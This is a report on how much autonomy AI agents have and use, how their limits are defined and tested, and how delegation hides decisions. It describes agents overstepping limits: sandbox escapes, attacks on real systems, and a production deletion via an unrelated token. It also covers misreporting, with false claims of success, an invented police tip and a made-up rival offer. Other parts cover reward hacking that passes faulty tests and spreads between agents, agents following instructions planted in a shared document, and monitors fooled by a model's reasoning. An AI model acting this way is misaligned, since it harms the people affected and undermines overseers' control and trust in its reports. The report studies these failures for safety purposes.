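- They added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before.
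- They inserted a line stating outright that the model had reached a live computer on the public internet. It then never published the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but anything short of a plain statement had little effect on its actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the AISI incident. In simulated repeats, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

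But an agent can respect people's intentions only if it has some way to discover them. Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was a permitted target, and it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Missing information therefore explains some of its failure. The police tip is harder to excuse, because most people would know without a rule that they shouldn't invent a witness to a murder. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, but the police received it as a claim about a real case.

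The two explanations are compatible, and AISI (2026) accepts both. It says that test environments must prevent harm however models behave, and that models should respect the limits they are given. At PocketOS, bad design made the deletion possible, but the agent also made a bad decision. The company hadn't realised how much the token allowed, so the agent may not have known either. But the agent could see that the token came from a file unrelated to its task, and it could have asked before deleting anything.

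### What "bounded" can mean

Anyone who describes an agent as bounded therefore needs to say what kind of limit applies. An enforced limit holds whatever the agent decides, but only for the actions it covers and only if the agent can't find a way around it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

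Some limits also depend on the judgement of a second model, which developers can use to monitor the first and block or report dangerous actions. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in its incidents. However, a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated.

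A stated limit depends on the judgement of the agent itself, and its effect can fade during a run. In another set of replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before its next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
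| No reminder | 0% |

These figures come from moments when the model was already close to a harmful action, so they don't measure how often agents ignore instructions in ordinary work. In a simulated version of the incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

The two kinds of limit also need different tests. The organiser can check the limit on the workshop agent's card by attempting a payment of 20,001 euros, without running the agent. To check the instruction about the budget, the organiser has to run the agent many times in situations where overspending would help it finish the task. The results show only how often that model overspends in those situations, and this rate may change when the developer updates the model.

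## How much autonomy agents are given and use

Suppose the workshop agent is able to arrange the whole event without help. The organiser lets it do everything except pay deposits, and on Tuesday the agent also stops to ask whether the guests would mind a buffet. There are now three answers to the question of how autonomous it is:

- Its capability is what it could do alone, which is the whole job.
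- The latitude granted to it is what it may do alone, which is everything except paying deposits.
- The independence it exercises is what it actually does alone, which is everything except paying deposits and choosing the menu.

In this example, each quantity is smaller than the one before it, but that isn't always so. An organiser may let an agent negotiate a contract that the agent can't understand, and the agent at PocketOS used a permission that the company didn't know it had. Researchers measure the three quantities in different ways, and it is easy to mistake which one a figure refers to.

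### How difficult a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. METR calculates the 50 percent horizon in four steps:

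1. It pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
2. It gives the agent each task six times, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need.
4. It finds the point on the curve where the predicted chance is 50 percent.

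The curve is logistic. If people need time t for a task and the agent's chance of success is p, then log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log t, where a and b are fitted to the results. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. At the 50 percent horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and log t equals a / b. If b is 1, the odds halve whenever the task takes people twice as long. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours would then have odds of 4 to 1 on two-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon would be two hours.

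Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated the 50 percent horizon of models such as o3 at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

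This does not mean that an agent can work alone for a week. METR says the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also does not necessarily have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

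Estimates of long horizons are also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By May it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the November update added much longer ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. However, a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter.

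The same proportional increase in task length is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Improving a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

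METR's original tasks also leave little room for disagreement about what counts as success. Their instructions are meant to be complete, and a program can check the result. No program could check whether a Lisbon hotel suits 40 colleagues who need to talk to each other. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore included more open-ended work, such as a task in which models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to the required standard than models had a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

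### Real tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them without help, up from 23 percent in March. The results depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen reports that they failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

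In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The Rundown AI points out that the company's success-rate charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

The percentage of tasks that agents complete unaided depends on both their capability and people's behavior. A researcher who steps in to save ten minutes lowers the percentage, even if the agent would have succeeded. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the improvement between March and October may partly reflect better choices. If researchers gave the agents harder work, the improvement may understate their progress.

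Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Naam calculates that the best models of September should have had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes from its internal tasks.

The size of this gap is doubtful. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from scores on a general index of AI capability rather than taking it from METR's tests. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. But according to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. An agent with a time horizon of a week therefore may not be able to manage a week's worth of messy work.

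### Reading an agent's latitude from its code

The program around an agent's model may stop after every step to ask for approval, or never ask, regardless of what the agent is capable of. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose reading the program to find this out. This costs less than a live test, and the agent can't do any damage because it isn't running.

They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers checked the code for particular settings and rated each application lower, middle or higher on five attributes. For example, one setting controls when an agent waits for a person. An agent set to "always" asks after every step, one set to "terminate" continues until a person tells it to stop, and one set to "never" doesn't wait.

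| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications in the highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the computer it runs on | 7 of 10 |
| Interaction between agents | Fixed in advance | No set end | 3 of 10 |
| Human involvement | Consults the user at every step | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 |
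| Visibility | Dashboard or explanations for the user | No logs | None |

The first two attributes describe the actions an agent can take, and the others describe how people can follow and direct its work. Cihon and colleagues report them separately, which avoids some of the problems of giving each agent a single autonomy level.

The three raters agreed fairly well overall, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on actions was only 0.30. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so one setting does not show everything an agent can do.

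Most applications kept the AutoGen framework's default settings for human oversight, so the people who wrote the framework partly decided how much autonomy these agents had. One application, Composio, consistently overrode a safer default by running its agents' code outside a protected environment.

The code does not show how people will use the agent. A user may approve every request without reading it, or a developer may build a log that no user sees. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions require approval. For example, the workshop's organiser would learn little from approving each click if the agent could still pay a deposit with a single click.

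### What happens in actual use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports large-scale observations of how much independence agents exercise at work. It defines autonomy informally as how far an agent works "independently of human direction and oversight". The range runs from an agent that does exactly what a person asks to one that decides for itself what to do and how, with little human involvement.

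This definition combines discretion with freedom from intervention, although a system can have one without the other, as the fixed hotel-booking workflow does.

Anthropic took its data from Claude Code, its coding agent, and from its public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the API it could study only individual tool calls, and it took a random sample of 998,481. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying records for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them.

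Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may be one reason for the fall.

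The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic would have expected jumps at those releases if better models alone had caused it, so it concludes that the models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. It also found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

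The smooth increase suggests that something besides new models mattered, but it doesn't show how much capability remained unused. Anthropic also notes that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly 5 hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, these figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how long the work takes a person and the second measures how long the agent runs. An agent that used all of its capability to finish a five-hour job in 42 minutes would produce both figures.

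People gave Claude Code more latitude as they gained experience, but they also interrupted it more:

| Behavior | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Let Claude act without any manual approval | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupted Claude while it was working | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

In the approval data, new users had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had about 750. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other possible reasons. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some people may take a while to change the setting. And people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more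 from the start than those who gave up.

The interruption figures can't show how many users were watching, just as the two organisers' identical records did not show that one of them was hiking.

Claude also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer users a choice between approaches (35 percent of cases), while users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). Claude may have asked some unnecessary questions and failed to ask some important ones.

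### What single tool calls can and cannot show

In the data from other companies' software, Claude detected some human involvement in 87 percent of the tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67 percent for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Across all calls, 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Claude classified only 0.8 percent of the actions as irreversible.

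Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds because its manual checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved in a call, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A record can contain a person's words even though that person isn't directing the agent, for instance when software asks Claude to check a customer's message for abuse.

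These figures are upper bounds only on the human involvement visible in the records. A company may have employees check an agent's work afterwards, in a system Anthropic can't see. If the workshop agent drafted an email and the organiser read it before sending it from another program, the API call might look entirely autonomous.

Single calls also can't show how much of a task an agent did alone, and Anthropic had no reliable way to connect the calls from one task. Suppose the workshop agent makes 100 calls and a person is involved in 73 of them. The percentage is the same whether the person approved 73 searches but never reviewed the deposit, or approved the deposit and every other important step.

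Likewise, the 0.8 percent figure for irreversible actions is a share of calls, and the sample does not show what share of tasks include one. If each call had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). But irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the share of tasks that include one could be much lower. The sample also gives more weight to tasks with many calls, and nearly half of all calls were for software engineering.

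Anthropic also could not tell whether an action had real effects. Some of the calls with the highest risk scores appeared to steal data, but Anthropic believes many of these were security tests.

### Who makes the decisions

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), addresses some of these gaps by counting decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each one as the user's or Claude's. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

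This roughly matches the division of labour that the term "executive autonomy" describes, but Claude made about 30 percent of the decisions about what to do, and the planning category includes choices of approach as well as of goals. The study also counts decisions without measuring how much each one mattered.

Each message from a user set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The number depended on who was in charge:

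| Kind of session | Claude's actions per message |
|---|---|
| User made over 80% of the execution decisions | About 8 |
| Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions | About 16 |
| User appeared to be a novice at the task | About 5 |
| User appeared to be an expert at the task | About 12 |

The agent did more independent work per message in experts' sessions than in novices' sessions, although both groups used the same product. The difference remained after Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value and the model family. However, the study includes only interactive sessions. Anthropic says that a substantial share of activity is non-interactive, meaning that no person is exchanging messages with the agent. People probably intervene least in this kind of use.

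### Autonomy as a property of a deployment

In its February study, Anthropic concludes that autonomy depends on how a model is used in a particular setting and is not a fixed property of the model. The model, the user and the product jointly determine it. The model decides when to ask a question, the user decides when to interrupt, and the product determines whether actions require approval by default.

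The evidence supports the conclusion that the user, the model and the product together shape how much independence agents exercise. Users of the same product grant different amounts of latitude, and turns became longer in the periods between model releases. The conclusion also fits Castelfranchi's view that a system is autonomous from someone, for a certain goal and in a certain context. But the list is incomplete. At PocketOS, the hosting company's systems accepted a deletion without confirmation, and that company was neither the user nor the maker of the model or the coding product.

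The conclusion applies less well to capability. If a model can't compare two contracts, its user's trust won't change that. But capability also depends on how the model is set up. METR has to choose a program to run each model and give it tools, and it adjusts this setup before the main test to avoid needless failures.

Before release, a developer can test how difficult a task an agent can finish and how often it stops to ask when an instruction is unclear. But tests can't show how many people will have turned off approvals by their 750th session, or what those people will then ask the agent to do. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers also monitor how people use agents after release.

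Developers still need to test agents before release, because monitoring detects a harmful action only after the agent has taken it. Testing can also reveal tendencies that the model has wherever people use it, such as a willingness to work around restrictions. But a test covers only the conditions in which developers run it. If testers approve every step, they learn little about how the agent acts without approval, so developers should also test it with as much autonomy as the product allows.

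They may also need to repeat the tests when the model hasn't changed. If the makers of a coding agent switched its default from asking permission to acting without it, new users would start with a more autonomous agent, and a company that tested only new models would not test the effects of the change.

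## How delegated subgoals take decisions out of human view

When the workshop agent does all the work itself, the organiser can find nearly every choice in one record. But if the agent passes part of the task to a subagent, the subagent's choices are in a separate record, and it often sends back only a short summary.

### One hand-off, step by step

Suppose the workshop agent starts a subagent to arrange lunch. The organiser's mailbox contains an old message in which a guest mentions a severe nut allergy.

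1. The workshop agent writes a subgoal in words: "Find a Lisbon caterer that can serve lunch to 40 people on both days for under 3,000 euros." The organiser never set a limit of 3,000 euros, and the subgoal doesn't mention the allergy.
2. The agent chooses what to hand the subgoal to. It could call a search tool and compare the caterers itself, but it starts a subagent.
3. It passes on some context and permissions. The subagent receives the dates and the venue's address and can send emails, but it cannot search old messages or pay anyone.
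4. The subagent does the work. It finds nine caterers, rules out five that don't publish their prices, and writes to the other four.
5. The subagent returns a summary that recommends one caterer at 2,800 euros. The summary leaves out the five it rejected.
6. The workshop agent merges the summary into its plan, where the organiser reads "Lunch for 40 on both days: 2,800 euros".

| Step | What has to be decided | What decides | Record a person could find |
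|---|---|---|---|
| Write the subgoal | What to achieve, and which limits to mention | Workshop agent | The instruction, but no list of what it omits |
| Choose a tool or subagent | Whether to keep the later choices or hand them over | Workshop agent | The call, and perhaps a written reason |
| Pass on context and permissions | What the subagent can know and do | Workshop agent, within the developers' settings | The text it passed on, and the settings |
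| Do the work | Which caterers to consider, reject and contact | Subagent | The subagent's own record, if the system keeps it |
| Return a result | Which findings to report | Subagent | The summary |
| Merge the result | Whether to accept, question or check it | Workshop agent | The plan, and any check the agent made |

Neither agent has hidden anything, and a well-built system records every step. But the important facts are omissions, and the finished plan gives the organiser no reason to look for them. The organiser would have to compare the subagent's instruction with the mailbox to notice the missing allergy, and open the subagent's record to learn about the five rejected caterers.

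### Tools, subagents and other organisations' agents

How many decisions the organiser doesn't see depends on what the workshop agent delegates the work to. A subagent makes new choices during the task. A tool such as a venue search can also involve some judgement, because its programmers chose how to rank the hotels, but they did so before the task began.

Suppose the caterer uses its own agent to answer enquiries, and the workshop agent asks it to propose a menu. The caterer's agent isn't a subagent of the organiser's system, even though one of that system's subagents sent it the request, because its principal is the caterer.

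| | Currency converter | Catering subagent | Caterer's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it acts for | Nobody; it performs an operation | The organiser | The caterer |
| What it decides | Nothing about the workshop | Which caterers to consider and recommend | What to offer, and what to disclose |
| What the organiser can inspect | The input and the output | The full record, if the system keeps it | Only the messages it sent and received |

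*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) compares the choices open to an agent at this point. The agent can do the work itself, use a subagent whose abilities it knows, turn to an outside agent it has reason to trust, or try one it has never dealt with. These choices differ in cost and in the chance of a good result.

The choice also affects who can fix a problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three settings. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can change any of them. Where several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, none can control the whole system alone. On the open internet, there is no central authority. The workshop agent could work in all three settings in one afternoon by starting a subagent, using a shared booking platform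 and writing to an unknown caterer's agent.

Experience with one company's agents is a limited guide to what happens when agents from different companies work together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some failures arise only when agents have separate principals or private information. Some familiar failures, such as losing the history of a shared conversation, require a shared process, so they don't occur when each agent keeps its own context.

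### How authority is meant to pass

The catering subagent will receive text from both the workshop agent and the caterers, so it needs a way to tell whose instructions count. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, assigns roles for this purpose. It defines a "principal" as anyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, and it names three types: Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals that build on Claude) and users. When Claude acts as an orchestrator, it takes the role of operator, user or both toward each of its subagents. An orchestrator can therefore fill a principal's role, although all these agents still work for the organiser.

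An agent gives instructions to its subagents and treats what they send back as information. If a subagent's summary ends with "Pay the deposit today", the workshop agent should consider why the subagent wrote this, but it doesn't have to treat the sentence as an order. The same rule covers instructions in emails, documents and search results. An agent that negotiates for somebody else isn't a principal, so Claude doesn't have to do what it asks. Without this rule, a caterer could take over the task by putting an instruction in an email.

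Under the constitution, operators may give users permissions equal to their own but no greater. If the same limit applies when agents delegate to other agents, a workshop agent that isn't allowed to pay deposits can't authorise a subagent to pay one.

These rules for how a model should treat the parties work only if it can identify each party's role. Anthropic acknowledges that roles are sometimes ambiguous or clear only from context. The workshop agent must also judge how far to trust the information it gets back. The constitution suggests that Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. A subagent's summary is harder to judge because it may be a competent summary of an unreliable website.

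### A plan that nobody knows in full

Even if every instruction comes from the right source, nobody may know the whole plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi attribute this to two gaps in knowledge. An agent that receives part of a plan may not know the other parts, and a delegator that leaves the steps open may not know how the agent carries out its part. The two can then work together on a plan that neither knows completely, though each part is known to at least one of them.

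Suppose a second subagent gets a good price for a room by accepting the hotel's ban on outside food, while the catering subagent is arranging outside food. Both have followed the workshop agent's instructions. The workshop agent can detect the conflict only if the venue summary mentions the ban, and it must then pass that on for the organiser to notice.

Falcone and Castelfranchi saw such plans as a source of flexibility, since the agent closest to a problem can adapt its part without consulting everyone else. With today's agents, however, the details of each part may not be available to any agent for long. Most of a subagent's information about its task is in the record of its run. If the system deletes that record after the summary arrives, no agent has the information to explain why five caterers dropped out, and the same model, if asked, would have to guess.

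Falcone and Castelfranchi's question of who checks the result comes up at every hand-off. The catering subagent could ask the caterer to confirm the booking, a third agent could write to the caterer separately, the delegator could keep the check for itself, or there could be no check. The answer may be explicit, or it may follow from the roles the agents already have. In a chain, leaving the check with the delegator can be misleading because the delegator may be another agent. Here the workshop agent delegated the catering, so it could keep the check without any person being involved.

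Some results are also much easier to check than others. A program can confirm that 2,800 is less than 3,000, but nobody can judge the lunch until it arrives. Tomašev and colleagues argue that tasks whose results are hard to verify need either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight, and they recommend stricter controls when an action is irreversible. Serving nuts to the guest with the allergy would be hard to catch beforehand and impossible to undo.

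### Requests that look acceptable one at a time

A subagent may carry out a bad instruction that a more careful one might question. Tomašev and colleagues explain this using the "zone of indifference", a term from research on human organisations for the range of instructions that people carry out without much thought once they accept someone's authority. They argue that safety training and system instructions set the boundaries of this zone for current AI models, which comply as long as a request doesn't clearly break a rule.

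Suppose the organiser asks the workshop agent to see whether the hotel will lower its price. The workshop agent tells the venue subagent to negotiate firmly and get 15 percent off. The venue subagent asks another subagent to write an email that will convince the hotel it is about to lose the booking. The email mentions a cheaper offer from a rival hotel that doesn't exist. Nobody asked for a lie, and each request would seem normal in an office. The change in meaning is obvious only if someone compares the organiser's request with the email.

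Tomašev and colleagues expect longer chains to make this worse, with each agent acting as an "unthinking router". They want agents to notice requests that are permissible but ambiguous in context, and to challenge them or ask a person to verify them. They add that a model trained to follow instructions and please its users may not readily challenge a person or another agent.

This argument comes from organisational research rather than an experiment, and the remedy takes up the organiser's time. If every agent in a chain of five sent its doubts to the organiser, answering them might take longer than booking the hotel.

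### How quickly choices and constraints disappear

Two calculations with invented numbers illustrate how losses can build up along a chain.

Suppose each agent reports one in five of the choices it makes or hears about to the level above, picked at random. The organiser then sees 20 percent of the workshop agent's choices. The catering subagent's choices have to pass through two reports, so the organiser sees 1/5 × 1/5, or 4 percent, of them. For a subagent one level further down, the figure is 0.8 percent. If each of the three agents makes 100 choices, the organiser learns of about 20 from the first, 4 from the second and probably 1 or none from the third.

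These percentages matter only if some of the missing choices are important. An organiser who hears about every payment and every change of date may not care how the agents worded their searches. The agents also don't choose at random what to report. If both agents consider the same things worth reporting, the workshop agent might pass on everything the subagent told it, and the organiser would see 20 percent of the subagent's choices instead of 4 percent. But the same kinds of choice would be missing every time, such as which caterers the agent never contacted.

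The other calculation is for constraints that the agents have to pass down, such as the nut allergy. If each hand-off has a 0.95 probability of preserving a constraint, independently of the others, the constraint survives n hand-offs with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 77 percent for five hand-offs and 60 percent for ten.

The independence assumption makes a large difference. In each row of the following table, 95 percent of constraints survive the first hand-off:

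| What happens at later hand-offs | Survive five | Survive ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every constraint has a 0.95 chance each time | 77% | 60% |
| Half the constraints always survive, and the rest have a 0.90 chance each time | 80% | 67% |
| Constraints that survive the first hand-off always survive | 95% | 95% |
| The chance falls by 0.05 each time, from 0.95 to 0.90 and so on | 44% | 3% |

The middle two rows fit cases where some constraints are clearer than others. "Under 20,000 euros" will probably stay intact through many hand-offs, but "somewhere people can talk" may be lost at the first. The last row fits a chain in which each agent rewords what it received and the meaning becomes vaguer. The simple formula can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

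None of the rows applies if the system attaches the organiser's original instructions to every hand-off. The tenth agent then receives the constraint directly, though it still has to recognise that the constraint affects its part. Attaching the instructions would not have told the agents about the nut allergy, which was in an old email rather than the instructions.

### Two weeks with six agents

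In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have real tools and can communicate with each other. They gave six agents email accounts, permanent storage, access to a chat service and permission to run commands on virtual machines. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with them, often trying to make them fail. The paper presents eleven cases of failure and five in which an agent resisted or behaved better than expected. Because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, the cases show that certain failures are possible but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

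Several cases involved false reports of success. A researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to delete an email containing a fictional password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking for confirmation it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the email on the provider's website. Any agent or person relying on Ash's report would have started from a false belief, which is why Shapira and colleagues consider such reports riskier than an ordinary chatbot's mistakes.

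Agents also left work running that nobody had clearly asked for. When a researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp up to date and watch for changes, it started two background programs with no end condition and announced that the setup was complete. In another test, a researcher told Ash and an agent called Flux to reply to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens (roughly the text of a short novel), and began designing a system for coordinating agents. The modest cost is less worrying than the agents' ability to take on a new project that no person chose.

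People who watched the agents could also misunderstand them. Before the deliberate test, an owner saw two agents exchanging messages, thought they were stuck in a loop and shut one down. In fact, another user had been prompting them every few messages, but the owner couldn't see this from the conversation.

In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the chat server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later added harmful instructions to the document. Ash followed them and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent one of those agents the link without being asked. Someone reading only that agent's messages would have seen a recommendation from Ash, with no sign that an outsider controlled the document.

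Ash ran on Kimi, so this case doesn't test Anthropic's rule that instructions in documents are only information. But the two agents that ran on Claude also carried out most of the requests from a researcher who wasn't their owner. They ran commands and listed files for her, although doing so didn't help their owner.

### Finding where a team of agents went wrong

Failures like these are easier to fix if someone can find where they began. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published a widely used classification of failures in teams of agents. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version, in which human experts examined five software frameworks on 150 tasks. The larger version covers 1,642 records from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). That version lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment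 between agents, and poor checking of results.

For the workshop, a design flaw might be a catering subagent that cannot ask about allergies. The conflict between the caterer and the hotel's ban on outside food would be a coordination failure, and accepting the subagent's summary without confirming the price would be a checking failure. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even when its members are capable.

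Later work suggests that checking is especially important. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the classification to agents that conduct investigations and found that checking failures strongly predicted failure of the whole task. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes several agents that worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the team still produced a confident answer.

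Identifying the agent that caused a particular failure takes more than sorting failures into types. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the agent and the step where it went wrong. Their "Who and When" dataset contains records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. In each record, people had marked the responsible agent and the step with the decisive error. The best method named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time but found the right step only 14.2 percent of the time. These numbers are mainly a baseline, since today's models are much stronger and may do better.

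The task is hard partly because an error can look harmless when it happens. If the workshop agent writes "12 May" instead of "13 May" in a subgoal, the caterer, the hotel and the calendar may all have the same wrong date. The first sign of the error might be a guest's complaint, many steps later in a different agent's record.

Some failures also have no single decisive step. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that accidents can arise from interactions between components even when each one works as designed. In the case of the hotel's ban on outside food, someone could blame the venue subagent for accepting the rule, the catering subagent for not asking about it, or the workshop agent for giving them separate tasks. Changing any one of these decisions would have prevented the problem. Even with records that explain every decision, a person would still have to decide who is responsible for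 the result.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

One agent's bad decision can also change how other agents behave. Vaid studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the visible tests for each problem was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test.

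Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When it worked alone, it cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, and the contents of this record made a large difference:

| What the shared record contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

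The last result is especially relevant to delegation because it shows that a bad decision can still influence other agents after a reviewer catches it. The reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code in the record still showed later agents how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 also cheated.

Agents also cheated without seeing an example. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one extra sentence saying that the system accepts work that passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence described the procedure, but many agents seem to have treated it as permission.

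Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If the agents had decided independently, the two rates should have been similar. The comparison alone doesn't prove that they copied one another, since some problems may be more tempting than others, but the results of other experiments in which Vaid changed only what the record contained support copying.

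Warnings helped if they came early enough. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheat with no label. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, the number fell to 12, and with two warnings to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated even after a warning.

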